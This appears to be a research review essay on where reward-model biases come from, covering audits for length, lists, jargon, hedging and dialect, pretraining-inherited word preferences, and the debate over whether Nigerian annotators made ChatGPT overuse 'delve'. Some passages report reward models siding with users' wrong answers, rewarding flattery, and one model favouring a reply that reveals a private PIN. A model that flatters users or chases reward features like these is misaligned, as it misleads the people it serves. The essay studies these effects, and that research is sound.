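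Part of the explanation for bold text is that the unaltered reward model already had a slight bias towards it. It scored the bold version higher in 57.5% of 200 test pairs, about two standard errors from an even split. Votes on bold text in this dataset cannot have caused the bias, because the researchers had deleted them all. A likely source is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model the researchers started from. Meta had already tuned it and it often used bold text, and some association between bold text and good answers may have carried over to the reward model.

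That doesn't work for lists, because the unaltered reward model was practically indifferent to them, at 51.0%. But the test pairs were identical apart from the list, whereas tuning compares whole answers. An answer with a list may also be longer or cover more points, which the reward model may favour. In a widely used version of UltraFeedback, the preferred answers averaged 198 words and the rejected ones 175, so a reward model trained on such data could learn to reward length and make lists more common as a side effect.

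This fits the covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues, because the covariance includes the effects of everything that tends to accompany the feature. A counterfactual pair is designed to exclude those effects, so a reward model can give both responses the same score even though tuning will amplify the feature.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that tuning can also amplify a keyword that raters do not favour, if it tends to appear in the better answers. If the early models tended to use "delve" in their more careful answers, annotators anywhere could have produced the habit by preferring careful answers.

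### Biased labels as a change in the pool

Adding unanimous pairs only crudely imitates an unrepresentative annotator pool. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) imitated one more closely. Its models recommended one of two jobs to a person whose name and pronouns indicated their gender. One job was held mostly by women in the United States and the other mostly by men. Whenever a preference label went against the gender stereotype, the researchers flipped it with probability $q$.

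Suppose a share $s$ of the labels already followed the stereotype. Flipping raises that share to

$$s + q(1-s) = q + (1-q)\,s.$$

Replacing a fraction $q$ of the annotators with people who always vote for the stereotype also gives the right-hand side, if everyone casts the same number of votes. Each value of $q$ therefore stands for a particular pool. If the votes were initially evenly split, $q$ = 0.15 gives about the 57.6% of the invented "delve" pool, and the 52.4% that Juzek and Ward measured corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.05.

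Gaebler and colleagues trained conventional reward models on the altered labels. They used each one to choose the best of several prepared answers to each prompt, then fine-tuned a policy on the chosen answers. As $q$ rose, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B recommended the stereotypical job substantially more often. Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B behaved similarly.

The bias also spread to film recommendation, which was not part of the tuning. The policies became more likely to recommend to women the films that women rate more highly, and to men the films that men rate more highly. This is compatible with Ali and colleagues' finding that group differences did not spread, because recommending jobs and recommending films can involve the same stereotype, whereas toxicity and emotional awareness are different qualities. A preference for a word could plausibly spread in the same way,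 from the kinds of text annotators judged to kinds they never saw.

Gaebler and colleagues chose among fixed answers and did not use reinforcement learning, so their experiment shows a bias passing from labels through a reward model into a policy, but not how much the bias would grow under stronger optimisation. They also got their original labels from language models, so no human annotator took part.

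### Separate reward models for separate groups

None of these experiments matches the proposed explanation of "delve" very well. Ali and colleagues varied who gave the feedback, but measured broad qualities and used no reward model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues traced a surface feature through a reward model into the policy's answers, but the bias they studied was artificial and unanimous. It remains untested whether a real group's mild and divided preference for a surface feature is strong enough to influence the reward model and then the policy's answers.

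To test that, researchers would train one reward model on each group's votes, tune the same base policy against each and compare the results. No published study appears to have done this. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It uses the PRISM data to train separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, but it tests only how well these models predict people's preferences and tunes no policy against them.

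Training a reward model on votes from one country only modestly improved its average accuracy on votes from new participants in that country. The experiment started with two existing reward models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and an 8-billion-parameter one from Tülu 3. Average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.1% for the small model and from 62.6% to 62.9% for the larger one. In South Africa, the small model's accuracy fell from 64.1% to 61.8%.

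Oh and colleagues also developed a training method that gives less weight to a vote the more strongly it contradicts the original reward model. With the best settings, average accuracy reached 63.4% for the small model and 63.0% for the larger one. The method assumes that strong disagreement is more likely to reflect an error or an extreme view than a national preference. If a country's preferences really did differ strongly from the original model's, its own reward model would learn less of that difference.

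Even the gains that did appear may have little to do with nationality. PRISM's conversations lean towards values and controversy, and training on any of them might improve a reward model, regardless of who voted. One check would be whether the Chilean reward model does better, relative to the Israeli one, on Chileans' votes than on Israelis' votes. The groups are also small. A country needed only a little over 20 respondents to qualify, and the researchers reserved about 15% of each country's respondents for testing, so in the smallest countries the test votes may have come from three or four people.

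These reward models would still be an easy starting point for the missing experiment. Researchers could tune one policy against the Chilean reward model and another against the Australian one, then compare the length and formatting of their answers. They would also need to tune policies against reward models trained on random groups of PRISM participants, each the same size as the country groups. If the policies tuned for different countries differed no more than those tuned for random groups, individual taste would be enough to explain the differences.

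## Audits: what finished reward models favour

Auditing a finished reward model is much easier than training a separate one for each group, which is slow and expensive. Anyone who can run the model can give it chosen answers and read the scores. Several teams have audited open reward models this way. The leading companies keep theirs private, though OpenAI has described an audit of its own reward signal.

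A reward model's scores show what it favours, but not why. That preference may come from the annotators, the language model the reward model was built from, or the answers the annotators had to choose between.

### How an audit isolates one feature

The basic tool is the counterfactual pair, two answers that differ in only one feature. To test "delve", an auditor could take an answer that begins "Let's delve into the causes of the war", change "delve into" to "look at" in a copy, and score both. If the original scores 2.31 and the copy scores 2.00, the word adds 0.31 to this answer's score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would choose the "delve" version about 58% of the time. The average difference over several hundred prompts estimates the reward gap for the word.

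Changing a prompt's dialect takes more than one substitution. "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?" in African American Language, which can drop both "is" and the possessive. Both versions mean the same thing, so if the reward model ranks the possible answers differently for each, it is responding to the dialect.

Making an answer vaguer takes more than swapping a word, so auditors have a language model rewrite the text. Rewriting tends to change other things too, such as the tone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* corrects for this by rewriting twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. The audit compares the two rewrites and ignores the original, so most side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

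Auditors can also ask people to judge the pairs, but what a disagreement with the reward model means depends on who the raters are. If they come from the pool that supplied the training votes, the disagreement is a fitting gap, because the model has learned something its annotators don't prefer. If they come from the target population, it could just as well be a sampling gap. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs both groups to judge the same pairs, and none of the audits below did this.

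### Jargon, length, hedging and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on a public collection of comparisons from the developer Skywork. It used 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, all of them Prolific workers in the United States and Britain except for the vagueness pairs.

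The reward models went against the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Disagreement varied widely by feature, from about 15% of pairs for lists, which both models and people favoured, to more than half for jargon and for vagueness.

Some of the difference in strength comes from how the audit counts. A reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so a slight preference can decide every pair. In a sample of Skywork's training data, the answer with a list won 65.5% of the time when the other had none. A reward model that learned exactly this preference would add 0.64 to the score of every answer with a list, and so score the list version higher in 100% of counterfactual pairs. A model that favours lists in nearly every pair may therefore have learned a preference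 no stronger than the one in its training data. But this can't explain why the two correlations have opposite signs, because a model that had learned people's slight dislike of a feature would give answers with that feature lower scores.

Jargon is the feature most like an overused word. Votes in the training data slightly favoured it, at 54.4%, but the audit's raters liked it less. The two groups may have different tastes. Their working conditions also differed, since the audit paid about $15 an hour and required a written reason for every choice. People who have to justify a choice may reject jargon that would have impressed them in a hurry. The paper also suggests that the difference may arise because jargon stands out more when nothing else differs.

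In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark, on questions with known answers, so they didn't need human raters. To test the effect of length, they paired a wrong solution to a school maths problem with a correct one of similar length (about 170 words), then with a padded version of the correct one (about 480 words). For hedging, they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer. For sycophancy, they had the user suggest a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right.

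| Reward model | Correct solution beats wrong one | Same, with correct solution padded | Accuracy lost when correct answer hedges | Sides with user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
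| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |

DeBERTa, released in 2023, has the familiar bias towards long answers. The four newer models are biased towards short ones, apparently because their developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for length. Few people would choose a wrong solution over a padded one, even if they find padding tiresome, so the newer models' bias probably comes more from the developers' curation than from any annotator's taste.

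All five of these reward models penalise hedging, usually even when the answer is wrong and the doubt is justified. By contrast, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT's contractors favoured hedged answers. The effect of human feedback on hedging evidently varies between reward models, and the instructions, the annotators and the curation could each explain the difference.

Fein and colleagues also found that the order in which a user lists the options affects the scores. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama's accuracy differed by 24 points depending on whether the user listed the correct option first or last.

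### Dialect and identity

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL) and White Mainstream English (WME), their term for what others call standard American English. They started with RewardBench, a benchmark that records which of two answers to each prompt is better. They translated its prompts and answers into AAL using ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. AAL speakers had helped validate these rules in earlier work.

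The 17 reward models picked the better answer about 4 percentage points less often in African American Language (AAL) than in White Mainstream English (WME), and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model gave a refusal the higher score when a question about an iPhone PIN was in WME, but favoured an answer that revealed the PIN when the question was in AAL.

All 17 models also gave higher scores to answers in White Mainstream English (WME) than to answers in African American Language (AAL), with effect sizes between 0.44 and 1.03 (0.8 is conventionally considered large). They did this even when the user had written in AAL, so a policy trained to maximise their scores would learn to answer AAL speakers in WME.

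On pairs that people had translated by hand, mostly from tweets, six models significantly favoured WME, nine favoured AAL and two favoured neither. This may be a poor test, because tweets without a prompt look nothing like chatbot answers. But the rule-based translations also have a weakness, because a reward model may treat their unusual spellings as typing errors. An auditor could test this by respelling the WME answers just as heavily in ways that belong to no dialect. If their scores fell as far as those of the AAL translations, the penalty would be for odd spelling in general.

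Mire and colleagues did not ask speakers of African American Language (AAL) which answers they would prefer, but they cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used standard English. Many AAL speakers may therefore want answers in White Mainstream English (WME). The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because almost anyone would consider it a failure.

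*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how reward models' scores changed when "I am a woman." or "I am a man." was added to the start of an otherwise unchanged answer. Some of the models were trained on Reddit advice forums, with upvotes used as preference votes. One of these, built on Llama 2 7B and trained on a legal advice forum, scored an answer higher with "I am a woman." than without it 98.8% of the time, and higher with "I am a woman." than with "I am a man." 90% of the time.

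The bonus for "I am a woman" was large enough to lower the model's accuracy. The model normally picked the more popular of two answers 79% of the time, and this fell by 18 points when the less popular answer began with that phrase. The percentages above don't establish the size of the bonus because, like the figures for lists, they could come from a tiny but consistent one.

### Whose opinions the scores resemble

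Other audits compare a reward model directly with groups of people instead of using counterfactual pairs. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score every option in multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted each model's scores into percentages, as if the model were a population of respondents, and measured how closely these matched each group's actual answers, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

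How closely a reward model matched respondents overall depended mostly on the model. On a second set of questions, from PRISM, overall closeness ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the ranking of groups by closeness was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education.

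This may not mean that the models' scores reflect those people's opinions. If a reward model gives both answers to a yes-or-no question the same score, the formula turns this into 50–50. A group that splits 55–45 then gets a closeness of 0.95, and a group that splits 80–20 gets only 0.70. If all seven models scored answers this way, they would all appear closest to the most divided groups. Ranking the groups by how evenly they split would show how much of the pattern this explains.

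Elle also added a description of a group to the prompt to see whether the scores would move towards that group's opinions. The effects were small, and most models matched the groups better without the description.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, compared reward models with people's choices between answers instead of their survey opinions. They grouped PRISM participants by nine attributes, such as age, religion and location, and measured how often nine reward models matched each group's choices. For each attribute, they reported the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

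Depending on the model, this difference was 8 to 16 percentage points for religion, 3 to 8 for location and 1 to 6 for gender. The differences by ethnicity were statistically significant for all nine models and those by location for eight. However, the test treats every comparison as independent, although each participant supplied many. Comparing only the extremes also exaggerates the differences for attributes with many small groups, such as religion.

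A reward model can agree less with one group than with another even when it doesn't favour other people's preferences. If one group chooses more carelessly than another, even a perfect reward model will match its choices less often. PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, so some groups may have asked about more divisive subjects.

In a second test, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then scored the answers. Non-religious personas scored higher than those of any religion, and American personas scored higher than African or Latin American ones. The scores reflect a language model's impression of each group, which may be a caricature. The researchers suggest that Asian personas scored fairly well because many annotators live in Asia, but annotation companies also recruit in Kenya and Nigeria, and African personas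 scored much lower.

### Separating the possible sources

Auditors can identify the source of a reward model's bias only by comparing two or more reward models that differ in a single respect.

| Kept the same | Changed | What a difference would show | Who has compared them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, answers and training method | Base model | The base model's contribution | Kumar and colleagues; Fein and colleagues; Christian and colleagues |
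| Base model | Whole dataset | The combined effect of the votes and the answers | Kumar and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| Base model and answers | Voters | A preference learned from one group | None of these audits |

Li and colleagues compared two reward models built on Mistral 7B but trained on different data. The difference between religious groups was 15 points for one model and 10 for the other, and the difference between regions was 8 points for one and 5 for the other. The training data therefore seem to matter, but datasets usually differ in both their annotators and their answers, so this comparison can't easily separate the two effects.

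### What the base model contributes

A reward model starts as a language model, and training it on votes doesn't erase everything it learned before. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for traces of the original language model in ten reward models. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary, between 128,000 and 256,000 words and fragments, as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "freedom" highest.

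Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers allowed for how positive or negative each word was. They suspect this bias carries over from pretraining, in which a language model learns to give common words a higher probability. It would lower the score of a rare word like "delve", so it is a poor explanation for models' overuse of that word.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical data with identical settings. Throughout training, they compared how each ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "family". The Llama versions ranked achievement words higher, and the Gemma versions ranked relationship words higher. The two language models' own word probabilities differed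 in the same way before any training on preferences.

The votes narrowed the difference but did not reliably remove it. With 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, it shrank early in training and then held steady for the last two thirds. Roughly 100,000 comparisons from another dataset closed it, except between reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen and those built on either of the other two. A public pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method is designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

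An inherited tilt can affect the policy twice, because developers often build the policy and the reward model from related language models. The policy has the habit to begin with, and the reward then favours it. Suppose the inherited part of the reward is $c$ times the logarithm of an answer's probability under the base policy. Leaving everything else out of the reward, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta c \ln \pi_0(y \mid x)} \;=\; \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1+\beta c}.$$

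With β = 10 and $c$ = 0.1, tuning squares the odds between any two answers. If the base policy chooses one of two openings 80% of the time, the tuned policy chooses it 94% of the time, even though no annotator voted for it. The value of $c$ is invented, and real inheritance is surely less regular, but the example shows how tuning could strengthen such a verbal habit.

Kumar and colleagues found a case where the data mattered more. Before training several language models on preferences, they asked each one which of two answers was better, and the models' biases differed. Flan-T5-Large favoured the prefix "I am white." over "I am hispanic.", while Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on the Reddit votes, the models converged, generally favouring "I am a woman." over the other gender prefixes and "I am black." over the other racial ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the untrained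 models had to answer a question while the trained ones gave scores.

The two findings are compatible. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, training made the direction of the bias similar across base models, but its size still varied. Fein and colleagues' results look similar. Skywork used one training process for its Llama and Qwen reward models, and both penalise padding. But padding lowers accuracy by 14 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and by only 8 in the Llama model of the same size.

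### What the candidate answers contribute

Annotators can only choose among the answers they see, and if a feature tends to appear in the good answers, annotators will favour answers with that feature even when they are judging quality.

The reward models trained on Reddit gave their lowest scores to answers with no prefix, possibly because of how Reddit users write. On a legal advice forum, a comment that opens with "I am a" may well continue with "lawyer", and readers have good reason to upvote it. In the other dataset that Kumar and colleagues used, from Anthropic, language models wrote the answers. The reward models trained on it scored answers without a prefix highest, perhaps because it is odd for an AI model to claim to be a woman. Neither point explains why "woman" beat "man", and the two datasets also had different voters, which may have contributed to the difference in scores.

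The 2025 token study compared the ten reward models with a website whose users had ranked about 7,500 things, people and concepts by choosing between pairs. The site's users ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked the phrase about 6,600th on average. The researchers suspect that training for harmlessness is responsible. If many answers that mention Black people are hostile, annotators who reject the hostility also vote against the phrase, and the reward model learns to penalise it wherever it appears. The site's users aren't a representative sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to reflect the annotators' considered opinion.

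Reward models may also favour the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers from a dataset covering 24 language models and measured how typical each answer was of each of ten well-known models. An answer counts as typical of Qwen, for instance, if Qwen gives it a higher probability than the other models do. Every reward model's scores correlated with typicality of at least one language model, either positively or negatively, with a strength between 0.2 and 0.4. The average strength across all ten language models was only about 0.1.

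Annotators could easily prefer some of Qwen's habits of phrasing, though they can hardly have a preference for its probabilities. The reward model might also favour the style of the language model it started from, or a style that was merely common among the winning answers. Language models supply most of the answers that annotators compare, so "delve" may likewise have appeared often in winning answers only because it was common in the better ones.

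Developers could rule out this explanation by having a language model rewrite the answers before anyone votes, so that a random half include the word and the other half exclude it. The word would then be equally common in good and bad answers, so the votes would measure the appeal of the word itself.

### Group preferences and shortcuts

A reward model's tilt towards a feature is a learned group preference if, all else equal, the annotators favour that feature and the target population does not. It is a shortcut if neither group favours the feature.

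The penalties for the order of the options and for the phrase "Black people" are almost certainly shortcuts, as is choosing a wrong solution because the right one is long. Developers can correct these shortcuts without deciding whose preferences should count, and Fein and colleagues propose a method for correcting some of them.

The bias towards lists matches both the training votes and the preferences of the audit's American and British raters. The biases towards confident and agreeable answers are harder to explain. Many people enjoy confidence and agreement, so annotators may have voted for both, but Fein and colleagues had no human ratings to compare with the reward scores.

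Of these features, jargon comes closest to being a group preference. The training votes slightly favoured it, the audit's raters liked it less, and the reward models matched the votes. But the voters and raters judged different texts under different conditions, and some of Skywork's comparisons come from datasets that language models helped to create, so not all the votes came from people. The differences that Li and colleagues found between regions and ethnic groups are also what one would expect if reward models learned some groups' tastes better than others, but they don't show which features those tastes concern.

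MultiPref would allow a cleaner test, because experts and crowdworkers judged the same pairs of answers. Researchers could train one reward model on the experts' votes and another on the crowdworkers', starting from the same base model, and audit both with the same jargon pairs. If the two reward models differed by more than models trained on random halves of the votes, the difference would have to come from who voted, since both would have been trained on the same answers.

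## Observation: word habits and other quirks in released models

Outsiders can't audit the leading companies' reward models, but anyone can read what the finished models write, which is how the argument about "delve" began. It is hard to infer the cause of a habit from the text alone, because several causes can produce the same habit. In two other cases, OpenAI investigated its own training process and published an explanation. These were ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and a 2025 update that made it flatter its users.

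### The rise of "delve"

The change is clearest in scientific abstracts, because millions were published both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, counted words in 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They estimated each word's expected frequency in 2024 by extending its trend from 2021 and 2022 in a straight line. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many. Nearly all the words that jumped in 2024 were matters of style, whereas nearly all those that jumped during the Covid pandemic named its subject matter, such as "remdesivir".

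These words also began to appear together in the same papers. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that 59.3% of papers with "delve" in 2024 also contained "underscore", up from 1.3% in 2022. This suggests a shared source, most likely ChatGPT, because separate fashions for each word probably wouldn't produce this overlap. For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write nearly 10,000 abstracts. It used "delves" 183 times per million words, compared with an average of 0.32 in PubMed across all years.

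According to *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), "delve" peaked in arXiv abstracts in the first three months of 2024, and the best-known AI words became rarer from April, when Paul Graham's complaint about "delve" went viral. Scientists may have started deleting these words from their drafts.

People have also picked up such words from chatbots. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation and found that the use of "delve", "meticulous" and other words ChatGPT favours rose abruptly after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, a short chat with a bot led participants to adopt its words. This complicates any later study of annotators, because someone who likes "delve" today may have learned to like it from ChatGPT.

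### Hern's hypothesis and the Nigerian replies

Hern argued in *The Guardian* in April 2024 that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the US, and that the workers who trained ChatGPT had left it writing "slightly like an African".

In Willison's summary of the argument, these workers vote on answers. But *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) quotes Hern as saying that they "provided examples of input and output", which sounds more like writing example answers for instruction tuning. A worker who writes "delve" in an example teaches it to the model directly, without a reward model. So Hern could be right about where the word came from even if reward hacking had nothing to do with it.

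Graham's tweet, which treated "delve" in an email as a sign of ChatGPT, drew more than 17 million views and many angry replies from Nigerians. TheCable (2024), a Nigerian news site, collected some of the replies. One user called the word "normal regular parlance in Nigeria". Another said Nigerians had learned such words in school and had used most of them in formal writing before AI existed. Elnathan John called Graham's remark "dangerous and colonial" and recalled that schools had flogged pupils for speaking their own languages.

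In *Delving Into Reader's Digest*, the Nigerian writer Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún remembers his father's collection of the magazine and conjectures that its vocabulary column, "It Pays to Increase Your Word Power", taught Nigerians to write "delve" and "panacea". He also points out that language models learn from magazines, novels and journals, so they could have met "delve" there without any annotator's help. They surely did, but that can't explain how often they use it. Juzek and Ward found "delves" less than once per million words in Wikipedia and in a collection of mostly news text, and about three times per million in arXiv abstracts, compared with 183 times per million for ChatGPT.

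The replies make it believable that "delve" is an ordinary word in formal Nigerian writing, but they can't show how much more common it is there than elsewhere. They also contain no information about the people who worked on ChatGPT.

Ugwuanyi, a linguist at the University of Nigeria, thinks prejudice explains why "delve" in particular attracted so much attention. One 2024 list of ChatGPT's favourite words put it ninth, behind "explore", "captivate" and "tapestry". An explanation based on Nigerian English would have to account for those words too.

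### Is "delve" a Nigerian word?

Three studies have checked Hern's claim about usage against collections of real text.

| Study | Text | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juzek and Ward | International Corpus of English, about a million words for most varieties | 21 overused words | No variety stands out |
| Chooi | Written Nigerian part of the same corpus, and a US corpus | Word pairs containing "delve" | 12.5 per million in Nigerian text, 3.1 in US text |
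| Ugwuanyi | News websites since 2010 | "delve into" | Highest in several Asian countries, including Malaysia and India; Nigeria not near the top |

Chooi's fourfold difference is the only result in Hern's favour, and it rests on five word pairs in the Nigerian text and 22 in the American. If every pair were independent evidence, the true ratio could plausibly be anything from 1.2 to 11. The uncertainty may be greater, because a word in mid-sentence belongs to two pairs, such as "to delve" and "delve into", so the five Nigerian pairs could come from as few as three uses of "delve".

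For "delve", Juzek and Ward's check has the same weakness. Such a rare word turns up only a few times in a million words, so a real fourfold difference could easily go unnoticed. Their result is better evidence about the list as a whole. If ChatGPT's vocabulary had come from one national variety, many of the 21 words should be common in that variety, but Juzek and Ward found no variety where this was so.

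Ugwuanyi fairly concludes that the corpus evidence doesn't support Hern, but that evidence doesn't refute him either. Hern's claim requires Nigeria to rank above England and the US, but not above Malaysia. The news corpus also includes articles published after ChatGPT's release, and use of "delve into" in it nearly tripled in 2023, so some of the differences between countries may reflect how much their journalists use chatbots. Hern was also writing about business English, which none of these studies examined separately.

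The Asian figures are consistent with a different version of the hypothesis. Nearly half of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and "delve" may be common in some of the places where companies recruit. But people who use a word don't necessarily prefer it in text they rate. Juzek and Ward's raters in India tended to choose the abstracts without "delve".

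Spelling would be a better place to look for traces of annotators' English, because Nigeria, Kenya and India inherited British conventions and the choice between "colour" and "color" doesn't affect the quality of an answer. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, searched 21 public post-training datasets for 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms. American forms made up 76% of the matches overall and 80% in preference data.

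This count is only weak evidence against a strong influence from annotators in former British colonies, because language models write most of the answers that annotators compare, so it mainly shows how those models spell. It also includes both winning and losing answers. Researchers could instead check whether answers with British spelling win more often when the annotator comes from a country that uses it. PRISM records where its participants were born, but its answers may contain too few British spellings for this test. Ugwuanyi also cites a study in which annotators from India, Kenya, Nigeria and elsewhere felt constrained by strict quality rules based on Western norms. If the rules tell annotators to prefer American usage, their votes may not reflect their own English.

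### How tuning changed Llama's expectations

Juzek and Ward also looked for the source of the overused words inside a model. They tested two versions of Llama 2, the base version and the Chat version, which had gone through instruction tuning and RLHF. They fed each version two sets of about 10,000 abstracts, one written by scientists and one by ChatGPT-3.5, and measured its per-word entropy, which is low when a model gives most of the probability to a few possible next words. They later repeated the test with newer Llama models.

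| Model | Scientists' abstracts, base → tuned | ChatGPT's abstracts, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.616 → 1.051 | 1.633 → 0.886 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.862 → 1.174 | 1.928 → 1.165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.854 → 1.731 | 1.838 → 1.653 |

Tuning made every model more confident about both kinds of text, especially ChatGPT's. In Llama 2, entropy fell by 0.75 on ChatGPT's abstracts and by 0.57 on the scientists'. The base and tuned versions share an architecture, so Juzek and Ward conclude that the architecture is probably not the main reason for the overused words and that instruction tuning or RLHF might be.

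This conclusion is reasonable but loosely supported, because the measure covers whole abstracts and the overused words are a small part of them. ChatGPT's prose is also smooth and regular, and a model tuned to write that way would probably predict it more easily even if it contained no "delves". A sharper test would compare the probabilities that each version of the model gives to "delves" and "examines" in sentences like "This study delves into". Even that test could not separate the effect of annotators' votes from that of the example answers.

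### Before and after an annotation platform left Nigeria

Chooi looked for the annotators' influence by comparing Llama models released before and after March 2024, when Scale AI's platform Remotasks cut off its workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. If Nigerians had worked on the first model and not on the second, their influence should show up as a difference in how tuning changed the two. Chooi skipped Llama 3 because it came out only a month after the cutoff, and Nigerians might still have worked on it.

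Chooi had the base and tuned versions of both models answer the same two sets of test prompts, then counted every pair of adjacent words in the answers. Chooi compared these counts with those from the written Nigerian corpus and the US corpus using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if two texts use every word pair equally often and 1 if they have no pairs in common.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian text | Distance from US text | US minus Nigerian |
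|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 13B, Chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Instruct | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The last column shows how much closer each model is to the Nigerian text than to the American. The figure is the same for both base models. Tuning raised it by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1. The gap between these changes, 0.0049, is the difference-in-differences, which Chooi tentatively attributes to the Nigerian annotators.

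Tuning moved both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 further from both the American and the Nigerian corpora. Llama 2 moved away from the American text by 0.0066 and from the Nigerian text by 0.0033, so Chooi's description of it as having moved toward Nigerian English is true only in a relative sense. Llama 3.1 moved away from both by much more, 0.0160 and 0.0176.

These changes are small compared with the 0.66 gap between the two corpora on the same scale. Chooi gives no margin of error, and one model from each side of the shutdown is too few to show how much two tuned models would differ regardless of the shutdown. The base models are also closer to the Nigerian text than to the American, although annotators had no part in training them, most likely because the corpora contain different kinds of writing. Chooi acknowledges this problem and found no pair of corpora that would avoid it.

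#### Contractions

Chooi next looked for the word pairs behind the shift. A pair scored high if it was more common in one country's corpus and tuning had also made it more common in the corresponding model, relative to the other model. The top ten pairs for Nigerian English and Llama 2 include "it is" and "is not", while those for American English and Llama 3.1 include "it's a" and "it's not".

This fits what linguists have written about Nigerian English. Most Nigerians learn English at school, where teachers stress formality, and a formal style signals education. Chooi also answers the objection that tuning makes every model more formal, noting that Llama 3.1 moved towards contractions when it was tuned.

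That answer rules out a universal effect of tuning, but Meta could have changed its instructions between the two models. If it had decided in 2024 that its chatbot sounded stiff, the same annotators would have produced the same result. The rest of the two lists also points to a difference in genre. The American list includes "I was", "and then" and "do you", which are typical of stories and conversation, while the Nigerian list includes "such as", "should be" and "can be", which are typical of essays and reports. In any country, contractions are more common in stories and conversation than in essays and reports. Many young Nigerians also use them, as in a survey that Chooi cites, where 87% of students at a Nigerian institution used contractions in their writing.

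#### Were there Nigerian annotators?

Chooi infers from circumstantial evidence that Nigerians contributed to Llama 2. Chooi argues that it is "highly likely" that Meta used Scale AI, since Meta later bought 49% of the company. But Scale AI had workers in many countries doing many kinds of task. Nobody outside the two companies has shown that Nigerians voted on Llama 2's answers, or that they had stopped contributing by the time of Llama 3.1, which could have used preference data from before the shutdown.

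The counts of "delve" don't support Hern much either. Word pairs containing it rose from one in the base version of Llama 2 to seven in the Chat version, and from two to twelve in the Llama 3.1 answers. The proportional increase was larger for Llama 2, but Llama 3.1 Instruct used the word more often, at about 49 pairs per million against 31 for Llama 2 Chat, after the Nigerians had supposedly gone. The counts are too small for either comparison to mean much, and Chooi draws no conclusion from them.

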